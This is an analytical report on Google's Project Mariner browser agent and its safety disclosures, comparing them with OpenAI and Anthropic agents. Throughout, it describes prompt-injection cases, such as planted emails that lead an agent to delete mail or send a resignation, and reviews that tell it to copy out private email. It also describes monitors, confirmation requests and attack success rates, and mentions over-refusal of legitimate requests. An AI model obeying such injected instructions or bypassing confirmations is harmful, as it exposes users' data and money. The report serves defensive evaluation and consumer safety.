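For Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind also trained the model itself. The team collected thousands of successful attacks, paired them with responses in which the model ignored the injected instruction and did what the user had asked, and trained Gemini on the pairs. The training examples included the email function but not the calendar function, to test whether the lesson carried over to an unfamiliar tool. These are the attack success rates for stealing a passport number, with no other defences in place:

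| Tool | Attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues summarise this as an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the average fall in percentage points, from roughly 89% to 42%. The training almost eliminated attacks that rely on random text. It did far less against TAP, which uses ordinary language, especially with the calendar, where its most effective message still worked in 473 of 500 conversations. Google's phrase "our most secure model family to date" is consistent with these results, because it compares Gemini 2.5 only with earlier Gemini models.

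Google DeepMind deserves credit for publishing the less flattering figures. On 1,799 prompts with attacks written for Gemini 2.0, the success rate had fallen from 92% to 18%, but the paper explains that this result alone would have made the new model look more robust than it was. The team also showed that combining defences can help. Adding the warning cut TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.5 in the calendar test from 94.6% to 6.2%.

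### How far the results apply to a browser agent

None of the reported attacks took place in a browser. The researchers tested mostly text, while Mariner worked from screenshots. They counted an attack as successful if it caused one extra function call. A browser agent takes dozens of small steps, so an attacker has more chances to interfere but may also need a longer chain of actions to succeed. Mariner also used a different model, which Konzelmann described as a recent version of Gemini that Google had tuned for taking actions. Nobody outside the company could know whether the tuning had made it easier or harder to attack.

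The figures could well be too high for a finished product, which has protections beyond the model. Shi and colleagues also assumed that the malicious text always reached the model, but a real attacker would first have to get the agent to visit the page containing that text.

However, the two strongest defences suit an email assistant better than a browser agent. A warning against revealing private information gets in the way when the user wants shoes delivered, because the agent has to type the user's home address into a form. The check on whether an action makes sense works well when the user asks for a summary and the model tries to send an email, but the researchers acknowledge that it is weaker when the attacker's goal resembles the user's. During a purchase, the user expects the agent to type personal details into a web page, so the check might not detect that it is the wrong page.

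The paper therefore gives subscribers a good reason to be careful, but it doesn't give a failure rate for the agent they were paying for. The researchers also modelled attacks that trigger financial transactions but left out the results because the general trends were similar. Those results would have been the most relevant in the paper, since Google advertised the agent as able to buy things.

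## June 2025 onward: the help page, terms and privacy notice for subscribers

Subscribers had to read the help page, "How to use Project Mariner", to learn how Mariner itself could go wrong. There, Google describes three safeguards, admits they may not work, and tells users when to watch the agent closely. No surviving text from Google gives consumers a fuller account of Mariner's risks.

Google may have written the safety text at launch or added it months later, because the only stored copy found is from 9 March 2026, eight weeks before Google closed the agent. Some of the features the text covers existed by June 2025, when TestingCatalog, a news site about AI products, reported that subscribers were getting frequent permission requests and had a setting for whether Mariner could store or share screenshots. But that report doesn't show that Google had already told subscribers in writing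 that the safeguards could fail.

### Three safeguards and their limits

Google says Mariner should ask for confirmation before an action with significant consequences, such as accepting terms of service or completing a financial transaction. The agent should also recognise and refuse certain prohibited tasks. When a website asks for a password or payment details, the agent may pause and have the user take over.

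Google hedged its descriptions of these safeguards. It says Mariner "aims to" request confirmation and "may" pause for a password. It adds that the reliability of these features is "still under active development" and that they are "not a substitute for your active oversight". This is far more careful than its claim in December 2024 that its work on prompt injection "prevents" fraud. Google also puts most of the burden on the user, because it describes the safeguards as "supplementary measures" to the user's own supervision.

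Google's advice on supervision is fairly specific, and someone new to browser agents could follow it. It asks users to watch closely during important tasks, when the agent is logged in to a website with sensitive data, and whenever an unintended action could do harm. Users should also be ready to press "pause" or "cancel".

The safeguard against prohibited tasks is harder to assess because its scope depends on another document. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* dates from 17 December 2024, six days after the company announced Mariner. Most of its rules concern "generating or distributing content", which suits a chatbot better than an agent that clicks buttons, but some also cover agents well. A user who had Mariner post false reviews would break the rule against deceptive actions. A landlord who let it reject rental applicants without supervision would probably break the rule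 on automated decisions in areas such as housing. But if a user had the agent reserve every Saturday table at a popular restaurant to resell them, the user would create no harmful content, and no rule would clearly apply unless the resale were illegal.

Google's promise on the help page also covers only "certain tasks" that may violate the policy. Mariner may therefore carry out other tasks that the policy forbids, and subscribers had no way to find out which ones.

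### Accepting terms: from a ban to a confirmation request

The trusted testers' agent could not accept terms of service for them. By March 2026, Google was giving this as an example of something Mariner could do once the user confirmed it. Under the ban, users had to tick the box on the website themselves, where they could at least read the terms. With a confirmation request, they can approve the step from Mariner's task list, and many will do so without reading anything. If the request doesn't appear, the agent may agree to a contract in the user's name without the user's knowledge.

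The rule on card details is harder to trace. Google told TechCrunch in December 2024 that the agent could not enter them. Data Phoenix's *Google's Project Mariner is an agent that browses the web*, another report on the launch, confirms the bans on accepting terms and cookies but lists entering card details among the steps that needed the user's approval. On either account, testers had a firmer assurance than subscribers, who were told only that the agent "may" pause.

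The help page does not mention cookies. Many websites open with a cookie consent banner, and a subscriber could not tell whether the agent would accept, reject or ignore it. Independent researchers later measured how browser agents respond to these banners.

Google gave no reason on the help page for relaxing the rules. It probably did so because an agent that hands control back at every terms box and cookie banner is not much use in the background. In June 2025, subscribers were already complaining, according to TestingCatalog, that Mariner was slow and needed a lot of manual oversight even for a basic Google search. TestingCatalog also reported that Mariner asked for confirmation whenever it tried to reach personal information, which is broader than what Google promised on the help page. The agent may therefore have asked more often than the page suggests, at least in its first weeks.

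Google was more exact about two later products than it had been about Mariner. Gemini Agent, which was also offered to Ultra subscribers, carries out tasks in a remote browser and in apps such as Gmail. *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* describes its safeguards. Auto browse works in the user's own Chrome browser and was also available on the cheaper AI Pro plan. Its help page is *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*.

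| Action | Mariner for testers, December 2024 | Mariner, March 2026 | Gemini Agent, March 2026 | Auto browse, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting terms of service | Barred | Asks for confirmation | Not listed | May have the user do it |
| Completing a payment | Asks for confirmation | Asks for confirmation | Asks for confirmation | May have the user do it |
| Entering card details | Barred, or allowed after confirmation (reports differ) | May have the user do it | May have the user do it | Not listed |
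| Accepting cookies | Barred | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Sending messages | Not listed | Not listed | Asks for confirmation | Asks for confirmation |
| Submitting web forms | Not listed | Not listed | Asks for confirmation | Asks for confirmation |

The dates are those of the stored copies. Google hedged the later entries with phrases such as "aims to" and "designed to", but the lists for the newer agents are still more useful. Gemini Agent users could look up whether the agent would ask before sending an email, which Mariner subscribers had to guess.

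Auto browse also partly returned to the testers' rules, because the agent may leave accepting terms and completing payments to the user. Google may have been stricter because auto browse works in a browser where the user may already be logged in to many accounts. The change suggests that Google did not see confirmation requests as the only workable way to handle these steps.

### Booking a flight to Singapore

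Google gives subscribers the example task "Book me a flight from SF to Singapore next Friday on Google Flights." An ordinary flight booking uses all three safeguards. Google doesn't explain how they apply to this example, so the stages below apply its descriptions to a typical booking.

1. The user submits the request. The agent checks whether the task is prohibited and should let it through. If it wrongly refuses, the user loses a minute.
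2. The agent searches for flights. It has to decide which day "next Friday" means, how many people are travelling, and whether they need a return ticket. None of the three safeguards covers a wrong guess.
3. The agent chooses a flight. The user hasn't given a price limit, an airline or a maximum number of stops. Mariner can pause when it needs more information, but Google does not promise that it will ask about any of these.
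4. The agent moves to the seller's website. Google's search products generally leave the sale to others. In Google's *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search*, for example, users of its AI Mode buy their tickets from an airline or a booking platform. The agent now reads pages that Google doesn't control, and again none of the three safeguards applies.
5. The seller asks the user to sign in and enter the passenger's details. The agent should have the user take over for the password. It is unclear whether a date of birth or a passport number also counts as sensitive. If the agent doesn't pause, it may fill in the form with whatever it has, including a misspelt name.
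6. The seller asks the customer to accept the fare conditions. A confirmation request should appear. If it doesn't, the agent may accept a ticket that the user can't change or refund.
7. The seller asks for a card. The agent should have the user take over. If it doesn't, it may still be able to use a card saved in the user's airline account.
8. The agent reaches the final "Pay" button. A confirmation request should appear. If it doesn't, the agent buys the ticket.

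The most expensive mistakes are likely to happen in the second and third steps, well before any safeguard should act. If the user makes the request on a Monday and means that week's Friday, the agent might choose the following Friday and carry the wrong date through the rest of the booking without doing anything that looks suspicious. The agent might also choose the right Friday but misunderstand whether the user needs to leave or arrive that day. A late Friday flight from San Francisco lands in Singapore on Sunday morning, too late for a Friday meeting there.

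The usefulness of the last confirmation request, which is therefore very important, depends on what it shows. "Approve payment of $900?" would let the user stop an unauthorised purchase but wouldn't reveal the wrong date. A request with the date, route, passenger's name, fare conditions and total price would give the user a fair chance to notice. Google did not say on the help page what Mariner's requests contained. A careful user could replay the agent's steps before approving, but it might be quicker to check the booking on the airline's site.

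### What Google could use for training

By default, Google used Mariner conversations, but not screen captures or other page content, to train its AI models. Subscribers could change both settings with a checkbox.

These defaults are sensible but limited. A screenshot of an inbox or a checkout page usually reveals much more than the user's request, and it can contain information about people who never agreed to use Mariner. But conversations can be sensitive too. Google learns from the Singapore request when the user will be out of the country. If the agent needs a passport number, typing it into Mariner's text box presumably makes it part of the conversation, while taking over and typing it into the airline's form should not.

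Google explained this distinction much better for Gemini Agent. It told those users not to enter sign-in details, payment information or other sensitive data in the chat, and to take control of the browser instead. Mariner's page describes how users can take control but doesn't plainly tell them to do so when entering sensitive data.

The line between conversation and page content is also unclear. After finishing a task, the agent might tell the user that it booked seat 34A under a certain reference number. It read those details on a web page but reported them in a message, and Google doesn't explain which of the two settings applies.

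Someone may still look at data that a user leaves out of training. Google warned that it could review conversations and "browsing data" and use them to improve its AI. On the help page, it did not specify who would review the data, how long it would keep the data, or what "browsing data" covers if the user has excluded screen captures. Chris Smith of BGR wrote in December 2024 that he would want to keep his prompts out of Gemini's training. Google offered that choice on the help page but did not answer his question about advertising there.

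### Shared tasks and open links

Subscribers could share a recording of a task through a link. Anyone with the link could open the recording, and subscribers could not restrict access to particular people. The recording showed all the agent's steps, with a blank screen wherever the user had taken over. Google warned users to check for private information before sharing, and they could turn the link off later.

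Taking over from the agent therefore also protected information by keeping what the user typed, such as a card number, out of the recording. The recording still included what the agent typed, such as a home address.

The warning works well for a finished task, which the user can replay in full. It works less well for an active task, because a shared link automatically includes later steps. Suppose a user shares the Singapore search with a friend while the agent is still comparing fares and the recording contains nothing private. The user then resumes the task, and the agent fills in a date of birth and a passport number. The friend, and anyone the friend has forwarded the link to, can now see those steps too. Google disclosed that links update this way, but users have to connect that fact with the privacy warning themselves.

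### The terms, the store listing and two missing documents

The help page links to Mariner's legal terms, a Project Mariner Privacy Notice and further advice on using the agent responsibly. Searches found no copy of the privacy notice or the responsible-use page. Google may have removed them when it shut down the product, since AI Directory's *Google shuts down Project Mariner* reports that the agent's landing page now shows only a closing message.

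The missing notice probably covered some of the questions about review and storage. Google's *Privacy Notice* for another group of Google Labs tools states that human reviewers read and annotate users' interactions, and that Google keeps users' history for up to 18 months by default. Mariner's notice may have had similar terms, but a browser agent handles different data, so the 18-month default may not have applied to Mariner.

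A copy of Google's *List of services & service-specific additional terms* stored on 1 July 2025 lists three documents for Mariner. A later copy identifies them as the general Terms of Service, the policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, and the additional terms for Chrome and ChromeOS. None of them is specific to Mariner. AlphaFold Server, a Google tool for predicting the structure of proteins, has its own additional terms, prohibited use policy and privacy notice on the same list. Mariner arguably needed its own terms at least as much, because it can spend a subscriber's money.

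Mariner's help page has a heading on "user responsibility", but the text beneath it concerns supervision and leaves open who pays if the agent buys the wrong ticket. Google is clearer on the help page for auto browse, where it tells users that they are responsible for the agent's actions, including unexpected purchases.

Subscribers who wanted to teach Mariner a task also had to install a Chrome extension. Its store listing, Google's *Project Mariner Companion*, showed 20,000 users and an update on 7 October 2025. Google declared in the listing that the extension handled personally identifiable information, user activity and website content. It also declared that it did not sell this data to third parties outside approved uses, or use it for purposes unrelated to the extension's main function. These declarations are standard for the store and cover only the extension, not the whole service.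 The listing contains no warning about the agent's mistakes and no advice on supervising it.

### The help page without prompt injection

Mariner's help page doesn't mention prompt injection, although Google warned about it in the December 2024 launch post. A subscriber could read the whole page and conclude that the main risks were forbidden requests and the agent's own mistakes.

By contrast, Google explains prompt injection in plain language on its help page for Gemini Agent, the stored copy of which is only two days newer. It gives three examples of what could happen: the agent might post private information on a public website, send the user's emails to an outside service, or reveal what it has learned from connected apps. Both agents came with the same subscription, so a customer could have had a clear warning about Gemini Agent and none about Mariner.

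Google was evidently willing to explain the risk to consumers, so secrecy probably doesn't account for the omission. More likely, Google wrote Mariner's page first and didn't update it. The company also left old wording on Mariner's product page for months. The missing page on responsible use may have covered prompt injection, but readers would have had to follow another link at the bottom of a long page to find it.

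The gap affects how a subscriber would use the advice on supervision. Reading product reviews seems harmless, and Google suggests it on the help page as a typical task. Only a subscriber who knows about prompt injection would see a reason to ask whether the agent is logged in to anything while it reads them.

Google also says that auto browse restricts itself to websites and actions relevant to the task, as one of its protections against prompt injection. In the Singapore example, this limit should stop an instruction on a booking site from sending the agent to the user's email. Google did not mention such a limit for Mariner, so subscribers could not have known whether Mariner had one.

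Google is also more candid about ordinary mistakes on the auto browse page. It warns that the agent may click the wrong button, order the wrong quantity, buy something without permission, or report that it has finished when it hasn't. The last warning is especially useful to someone who plans to check only the agent's final summary.

None of the three help pages includes a failure rate, a test result or the name of anyone who tested the agent. The pages could link to a table of attack results, which would be out of place on a help page itself, or include a sentence on how often the agent asked for confirmation before a purchase in Google's tests.

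### Close supervision of ten tasks

At the start of Mariner's help page, Google says the agent can work on up to ten tasks at once. At the end, it asks users to supervise the agent closely "where appropriate". The two statements are compatible if only some tasks need watching. A subscriber could leave nine tasks, such as searches for recipes, gifts and playlists, to run unattended and watch the tenth, a flight booking. On this reading, the advice is reasonable and the product still saves time.

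Google's benefits page for AI Ultra members says Mariner can help users shop, book travel or do personal research. The first two usually involve money, and often a logged-in account, so they are among the cases where Google asked for close attention. The benefits page doesn't repeat that request. Its general warning that experimental features may "suggest inaccurate or inappropriate responses" suits a chatbot, but doesn't prepare users for an agent that might take a wrong action, such as buying the wrong ticket.

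Google does not state on the help page whether a login from one task carries over to others, which users need to know to decide which tasks are safe to leave unattended. For Gemini Agent, Google discloses that the remote browser saves sign-in details for future sessions, and gives users a button to delete them. If Mariner worked the same way, an agent looking up recipes on Thursday could have been using a browser still logged in to the email account the user had used on Tuesday.

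Mariner listed paused tasks under "Needs attention", and the Chrome extension could alert the user to them. A person can keep track of ten tasks this way as long as the agent recognises every risky step. If it misses one, it doesn't pause, so the user gets no alert and the task looks like the others that are going well. A user who relies on notifications will therefore miss the failures that Google warned about.

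Google could have reduced this tension by, for example, keeping the limit of ten tasks at a time for research on public websites and allowing only one in a logged-in account or at a checkout. This would have slowed Mariner on some of the jobs that Google advertised most, but it would have let one person with one screen supervise the work closely.

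## January to August 2025: what OpenAI and Anthropic published for similar agents

While Google was testing Mariner and then selling it, two competitors released agents that did much the same work, and both published figures on attacks against their agents. OpenAI issued its system card for Operator on 23 January 2025. In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covered a newer agent that combined Operator's browser with a research tool and a way to run code. On 26 August, Anthropic announced an extension for the Chrome browser in a blog post, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*.

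| | Operator, January | ChatGPT agent, July | Claude for Chrome, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Research preview for a limited group | Broader than Operator's | Pilot with 1,000 subscribers |
| Main risks | Harmful tasks, model mistakes, prompt injection | The same three | Prompt injection |
| Injection tests | 31 scenarios | Four tests of unknown size | 123 cases in 29 scenarios |
| Attack success rate before safeguards | 62% | No figure | 23.6% |
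| Attack success rate after safeguards | 23%, without the separate monitor | 0.5% to 33%, for the model alone | 11.2% |
| Asked for confirmation when it should | 92% | 91% | No figure |
| Outside testers for injection | Named individuals and two companies | Unnamed security organisations | No mention |

### What the injection tests found

OpenAI built its 31 Operator scenarios from situations where older versions of the model had been vulnerable. Giving the model written instructions reduced the attack success rate from 62% to 47%, and the final model's rate was 23%, or about seven scenarios. OpenAI reviewed these by hand and judged that only one was truly concerning, but it did not describe the others, so readers cannot check that judgment.

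The separate monitor, which pauses the agent when the screen looks suspicious, caught that one. It also caught all but one of 77 attacks from red-teaming sessions. It wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, or about one in 300, so a task of 30 screens would stop for a false alarm roughly one time in ten. After one session revealed new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day, though the 99% may partly reflect attacks that OpenAI had just taught the monitor to recognise.

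OpenAI reported how often ChatGPT agent resisted attacks, so the success rates here are those figures subtracted from 100%. Simple attacks on the agent's text browser worked 0.5% of the time. In the visual browser, where the agent clicks and types as Mariner did, the rate was 5% for irrelevant instructions, 22% for attempts to steal information already in the conversation, and 33% when the agent had to fetch the information first. An example of the last type would be a shoe review that tells the agent to open the user's email and copy out a message.

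On both data-theft tests, ChatGPT agent did slightly worse than the latest version of Operator, whose rates were 20% and 25%. OpenAI published the older figures beside the new ones. But it gave no rate for the whole product, including its monitors and confirmations, so users could not tell how much of the 33% the other safeguards would stop.

Anthropic did test its model and safeguards together. In one of its 123 test cases, a fake email from the user's employer contained instructions to delete emails for "mailbox hygiene". Before the new safeguards, Claude deleted them without asking. The safeguards stopped that attack and cut the total number of successful attacks from about 29 to about 14.

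A second test used four types of attack that a person would probably miss, such as hidden form fields and instructions in a tab's title. The rate in this test fell from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic didn't say how many attacks the test included, so the zero may be based on very few trials.

### Mistakes, misuse and confirmation requests

OpenAI also counted the errors Operator made when nobody was attacking it. OpenAI gave a version without safeguards 100 typical tasks, such as making purchases and managing email, and found 13 harmful errors. The user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. In the other five, the agent sent an email to the wrong person, removed labels from emails in bulk (twice), ordered the wrong food, and set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.

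According to OpenAI, confirmation requests cut the risk from such errors by about 90%. In its tests on 607 tasks in 20 categories, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. In July, OpenAI reported an overall rate of 91%, which it considered an underestimate, with rates of 100% for financial transactions and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. Google told Mariner's subscribers only that their agent "aims to" ask.

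OpenAI also enforced supervision on sensitive sites. In "watch mode", Operator stopped working in an email account if the user became inactive or moved to another page. Google asked Mariner's users to watch closely in the same situation, but its help page describes no mechanism that stopped the agent if they didn't. Watch mode would have made it much harder for Mariner's users to leave ten tasks running, one of the product's main attractions.

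Anthropic relied more on keeping its agent off risky websites. It blocked financial services and some other categories of website, and advised users to avoid sites with legal or medical information. The extension asked for permission before publishing anything, making a purchase or sharing personal data, but Anthropic gave no figure for how reliably it asked.

Only OpenAI measured misuse by the user. In January, Operator refused 97% of test requests for illicit activities. By May, its refusal rate had risen to 100%, and it wrongly refused 13% of legitimate requests, down from 30%. The July results were mixed. ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, compared with 98% for the latest Operator.

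### Who did the testing

OpenAI's staff first attacked an unprotected version of Operator, and then the company gave access to red teamers it had recruited in 20 countries. These testers sometimes built mock websites and mailboxes because attacking a real site could have hurt somebody. OpenAI acknowledged that relying on these mock-ups may have hidden the worst risks. It named nearly 50 testers and two companies, Scale AI and Lysios.

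The July card discloses less about injection. OpenAI wrote that several cybersecurity organisations had attacked the agent, but did not name them. The well-known testers named in the card, including the UK AI Security Institute and the research group FAR.AI, studied whether the agent could help someone make a biological weapon. Someone skimming the card could easily think they had tested the browser. Anthropic mentioned no outside testers in its August post.

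Outsiders found attacks for OpenAI, but the companies themselves measured the success rates in all three documents. None of the documents fully explains who tested the agent.

### Why the rates do not rank the agents

The rates of 11.2% for Claude for Chrome and 23% for Operator don't show that Claude for Chrome was about twice as safe. Anthropic's rate includes its added safeguards, while OpenAI's leaves out the monitor that it considered its main defence. OpenAI chose scenarios that had beaten its earlier models, which made the test hard, and it counted some successful attacks that it did not consider dangerous. Anthropic ran its tests in an "autonomous mode" that skips most confirmations, so a user who kept the normal settings and read each confirmation request was probably safer than the rate suggests.

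Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many claims about which AI system is safer rest on comparisons of this kind, between rates that measure different things. The definition of success alone can change the result. In *RedTeamCUA* (2025), a set of attacks on computer-use agents, an attack counts as successful if it works in at least one of three runs. Suppose an attack works 11.2% of the time and the runs are independent. The chance of at least one success in three is:

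1 − (1 − 0.112)³ ≈ 0.30

The same agent would score 11% under one rule and 30% under the other. The gap grows with more attempts. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface without safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, while at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded.

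Even one company's results for the same safeguards can vary between tests. In November 2025, Anthropic retested the extension's original safeguards against an adaptive automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. With Claude Sonnet 4, the safeguards reduced the attacker's success rate from 13.8% to 10.7%, or by about a fifth. In August, they had appeared to cut the attack success rate by more than half. A change of model may explain part of the difference, since Anthropic did not name the one it used in August, but the choice of attacks probably explains a good deal too.

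A fair ranking would require one group to run the same attacks on every agent under the same rules, as *RedTeamCUA* does for Operator and two Claude models. The companies' own rates still show how much a safeguard helped on a particular test and that a substantial risk remained.

### New figures as access widened

When OpenAI opened Operator's model to selected developers on 11 March 2025, it added a section to the system card. Developers could change the model's standing instructions, which made its safeguards easier to defeat. They could also run it outside a browser, where a successful prompt injection might reach the files on a computer. OpenAI disclosed that the model scored only 38.1% on OSWorld, a test of operating a whole computer, and recommended human oversight for such work.

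OpenAI published again on 23 May, three days after Google began selling Mariner. It had replaced the model inside Operator, and it reported the results of rerunning its old tests in a five-page addendum. The success rate of prompt injections fell from 23% to 20%, a difference of about one of the 31 scenarios, so the new model was hardly more resistant. The addendum is still a good example of how a company can keep its users informed with a short document.

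Anthropic released its November results when it opened the extension to all Max plan subscribers. Attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time against the best combination of model and safeguards, and Anthropic warned that even a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

Both companies were still publishing such figures in 2026. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* gives a rate of 0.3% for Claude Fable 5 with all safeguards running. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test with the security firm Gray Swan, with an estimated success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts.

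### Does a research prototype need less documentation?

Google called Mariner a research prototype at every stage, and there is a reasonable case that a prototype needs less documentation than a finished product. Fewer people can be harmed, and users know the software is unfinished. It also changes quickly, so a detailed report may soon be out of date.

However, Operator and Claude for Chrome were previews too. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*, a security researcher's account of attacking the agent, notes that Operator was available only with ChatGPT Pro, for $200 a month. Google offered Mariner in a very similar way, through Google AI Ultra. Anthropic's pilot was smaller still, with 1,000 users. The store listing for Mariner's companion extension eventually showed 20,000.

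Anthropic also gave the attack rates as a reason for keeping the pilot small. It said it wanted them much closer to zero before a wider release, and it looked for testers whose work was not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. On this view, a prototype's users need the figures more than other customers do, because they are deciding whether to accept a risk the developer hasn't yet fixed.

The agent's small audience is a good defence of Google's brief announcement in December 2024. That defence is weak from May 2025, when any US adult who paid for the plan could start using the agent. Outdated results are also a manageable problem, since a company can date them and repeat the tests, as OpenAI did after four months.

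The argument for secrecy deserves more weight, because a table of success rates can help an attacker decide what to try. OpenAI's July card, for example, showed that data theft worked better than other attacks. OpenAI withheld the details of attacks and fixes so as not to provide "a roadmap for future attackers", but it evidently thought the rates were safe to publish. Google DeepMind had made the same judgement in May, when it published attack success rates for Gemini models.

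OpenAI did not always publish rates, though. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the agent in OpenAI's own web browser, describes in detail an attack in which a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive. The user had asked for an out-of-office reply. The post does not give a success rate for the attack. The three earlier documents were also not the industry norm, since the 2025 AI Agent Index found that agent-specific safety evaluations were rare.

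A system card does not make an agent safe. Embrace The Red got Operator to leak a user's data despite OpenAI's long list of safeguards. OpenAI later described another 2025 attack, which targeted ChatGPT's ability to research a user's emails and worked in half of its tests.

The figures let people outside the company disagree with its decision to release. On the day Anthropic announced its pilot, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and wrote that he had trouble imagining a world in which releasing such an agent was a good idea. Others might accept that rate for an agent that only compares shoe prices on public websites. Mariner's subscribers had no such figure to help them make either judgment.

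## October 2025: computer use in the Gemini API

On 20 May 2025, the day Google began selling Mariner to subscribers, Pichai announced in his keynote that it was bringing the agent's computer use abilities to developers through the Gemini API, with broader availability "this summer". Automation Anywhere and UiPath, which both sell office automation software, were already building with it as trusted testers. Google named four other early users (Browserbase, Autotab, The Interaction Company and Cartwheel) and said the capability would also come to Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses.

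The public preview opened on 7 October 2025, more than four months after the first companies could try the capability. Google DeepMind wrote that early users had built personal assistants and tools for automating work and testing software, and had seen "strong results". It urged other developers to test their own systems thoroughly before launch.

Google gave Mariner subscribers a finished agent. Through the API, it supplies developers with a model that proposes clicks and a service that checks them. Developers write the rest, including the code that asks a customer to confirm a purchase.

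### Which version ran Mariner

Google DeepMind confirmed in its October announcement that "[v]ersions of this model have also been powering Project Mariner". They also powered an agent for testing software and some features of AI Mode in Google Search.

The word "versions" means that the models in Mariner and the API may have differed. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025), the company built the released model on the June 2025 edition of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mariner's first subscribers, in May, almost certainly used an earlier model. Google did not say when Mariner changed models or how its version differed from the one in the API. The statement is good evidence that the two products shared much of their training, but it doesn't show that they would respond to a particular attack in the same way.

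### The risks Google explained to developers

In its developer documentation, Google describes three risks:

- **Untrusted content and scams.** The model may rely on false information or instructions on the screen. If a user wants to buy a Pixel phone and the model meets an offer of a free Pixel for completing a survey, there is "some chance" that it will complete the survey.
- **Unintended actions.** The model may misread the user's goal or a web page, then click the wrong button or fill in the wrong form. This can lead to a failed task or to data exfiltration, meaning that private data ends up with an outsider.
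- **Policy violations.** Someone may direct the agent, intentionally or not, towards forbidden activities such as getting around security measures or controlling medical devices.

Google's *Penggunaan Komputer*, an Indonesian translation of the documentation saved in November 2025, mentions the same three risks, so developers could read about them within weeks of the launch.

The Pixel example is helpful because readers can understand it without knowing anything about AI. It involves no hidden text, and the model falls for an ordinary scam that many people would recognise. But Google gives no figure for that "chance".

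By 13 May 2026, Google was also advising developers to avoid computer use for critical decisions, sensitive data, or "actions where serious errors cannot be corrected". It is unclear whether Google gave this warning at launch. Taken literally, the warning would rule out much of what Google had advertised Mariner for, such as booking flights.

### Buying shoes through the API

Suppose a developer has built a shopping assistant on the API, and a customer asks it to buy running shoes in size 9 for under $50. The purchase would go roughly as follows:

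1. The app and the model go through the usual loop of screenshots and proposed actions until the shoes are in the cart and the delivery form is complete. Google's safety service checks each proposal and raises no concern, so the app carries it out.
2. The model proposes a click on "Place order". The safety service should mark this click `require_confirmation` and attach a written explanation.
3. The app must hold the click and ask the customer. Google's original sample code displays the explanation and repeats the question until the customer answers yes or no.
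4. If the customer answers no, the sample code ends the task. If the customer answers yes, the app clicks the button.
5. The app sends Google a screenshot of the next page, together with a note that the customer approved the action. The model reads the page and reports that it has placed the order.

The safety service is separate from the model, which is a strength because a hidden instruction that fools the model into trying to buy a second pair still has to get past another system's check. The app also receives the explanation before anything has happened.

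The second step is the weak point because Google tells developers to treat an action as allowed if it arrives without a safety decision. If the service fails to classify "Place order" as a purchase, the app receives the same reply as for a harmless click and buys the shoes. Google has not published how often the service misses a purchase.

In the last step, the developer's code sets a value to "true" to indicate that the customer approved the action, but nothing in the documented exchange proves that a person saw the confirmation request. Google therefore also has to rely on developers to follow its terms of service, which forbid them from bypassing confirmations.

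The wording of a confirmation request can also mislead the user. In Google's example, the agent reaches a CAPTCHA and, in its explanation, asks the user to complete the challenge. But if the user answers "yes", the sample code has the agent click the "I'm not a robot" box. A shopping app that copied this design would show the customer only the service's explanation, so a careful developer would add the order details.

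### Optional rules for the model

Google also published sample instructions that developers can use to tell the model to stop and ask before it makes a purchase, transfers money, sends an email, posts on social media, logs in, downloads a file, or opens health or financial records. These instructions add a second layer of protection, but they are optional and work only if the model follows them.

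Parts of the text are confusing. It says the model is "FORBIDDEN" from accepting terms of service for the user, then tells it to ask the user to confirm before doing so. The instructions on CAPTCHAs have the same problem. Both could reasonably be read as a ban or as permission with a condition. Google had treated these as different policies for Mariner, which was banned from accepting terms for testers but later asked subscribers to confirm.

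The rules also require the model to fill in the whole form first and ask for confirmation just before the final click. This lets the customer check a complete order, but a web page can record what someone types before they submit it. Google's examples of information that the agent needs confirmation to reveal include card and bank account numbers, but not home addresses or phone numbers. A dishonest shop could therefore collect a customer's address even if the customer then refuses the order.

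### Duties that passed to the developer

Google ran Mariner's browser on its own virtual machines, but developers who use the API have to provide an isolated environment themselves. Google suggests a virtual machine, a container (a sealed-off space for running software) or a separate browser profile with limited permissions. The separate profile is probably the weakest option, because it keeps the agent away from saved logins but the browser still runs on the same computer as everything else.

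Developers also decide which websites the agent can visit. Google calls a list of blocked sites a good start and a list of permitted sites more secure. The shoe-buying app might permit only the shop and its payment provider. If a review contained an instruction to open the customer's email, the app would block the page even if the agent tried to follow the instruction. Mariner could hardly have used such a list, since its users could send it almost anywhere. A narrow product built on the API could therefore be safer than Mariner was.

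Google also advises developers to log requests, screenshots, proposed actions, safety decisions and the actions the app carried out. These logs would help settle a dispute over whether a customer approved a purchase, but they would also contain pictures of people's addresses and order histories. Google's advice on logging doesn't cover how long to keep the logs or how to protect them.

Google tells developers to clean up user-written text in prompts to reduce the risk of prompt injection. This might help if a customer pastes in a suspicious message, but not if the instruction is in a shoe review, which reaches the model through a screenshot. Google's separate advice to screen the agent's inputs and outputs is more relevant to that attack.

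Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) also shift legal responsibility to developers, who are "solely responsible for the actions and tasks performed by the service". Developers must judge whether the agent suits the job, what data it can reach and how much supervision it needs. They also agree not to automatically bypass requests for human confirmation.

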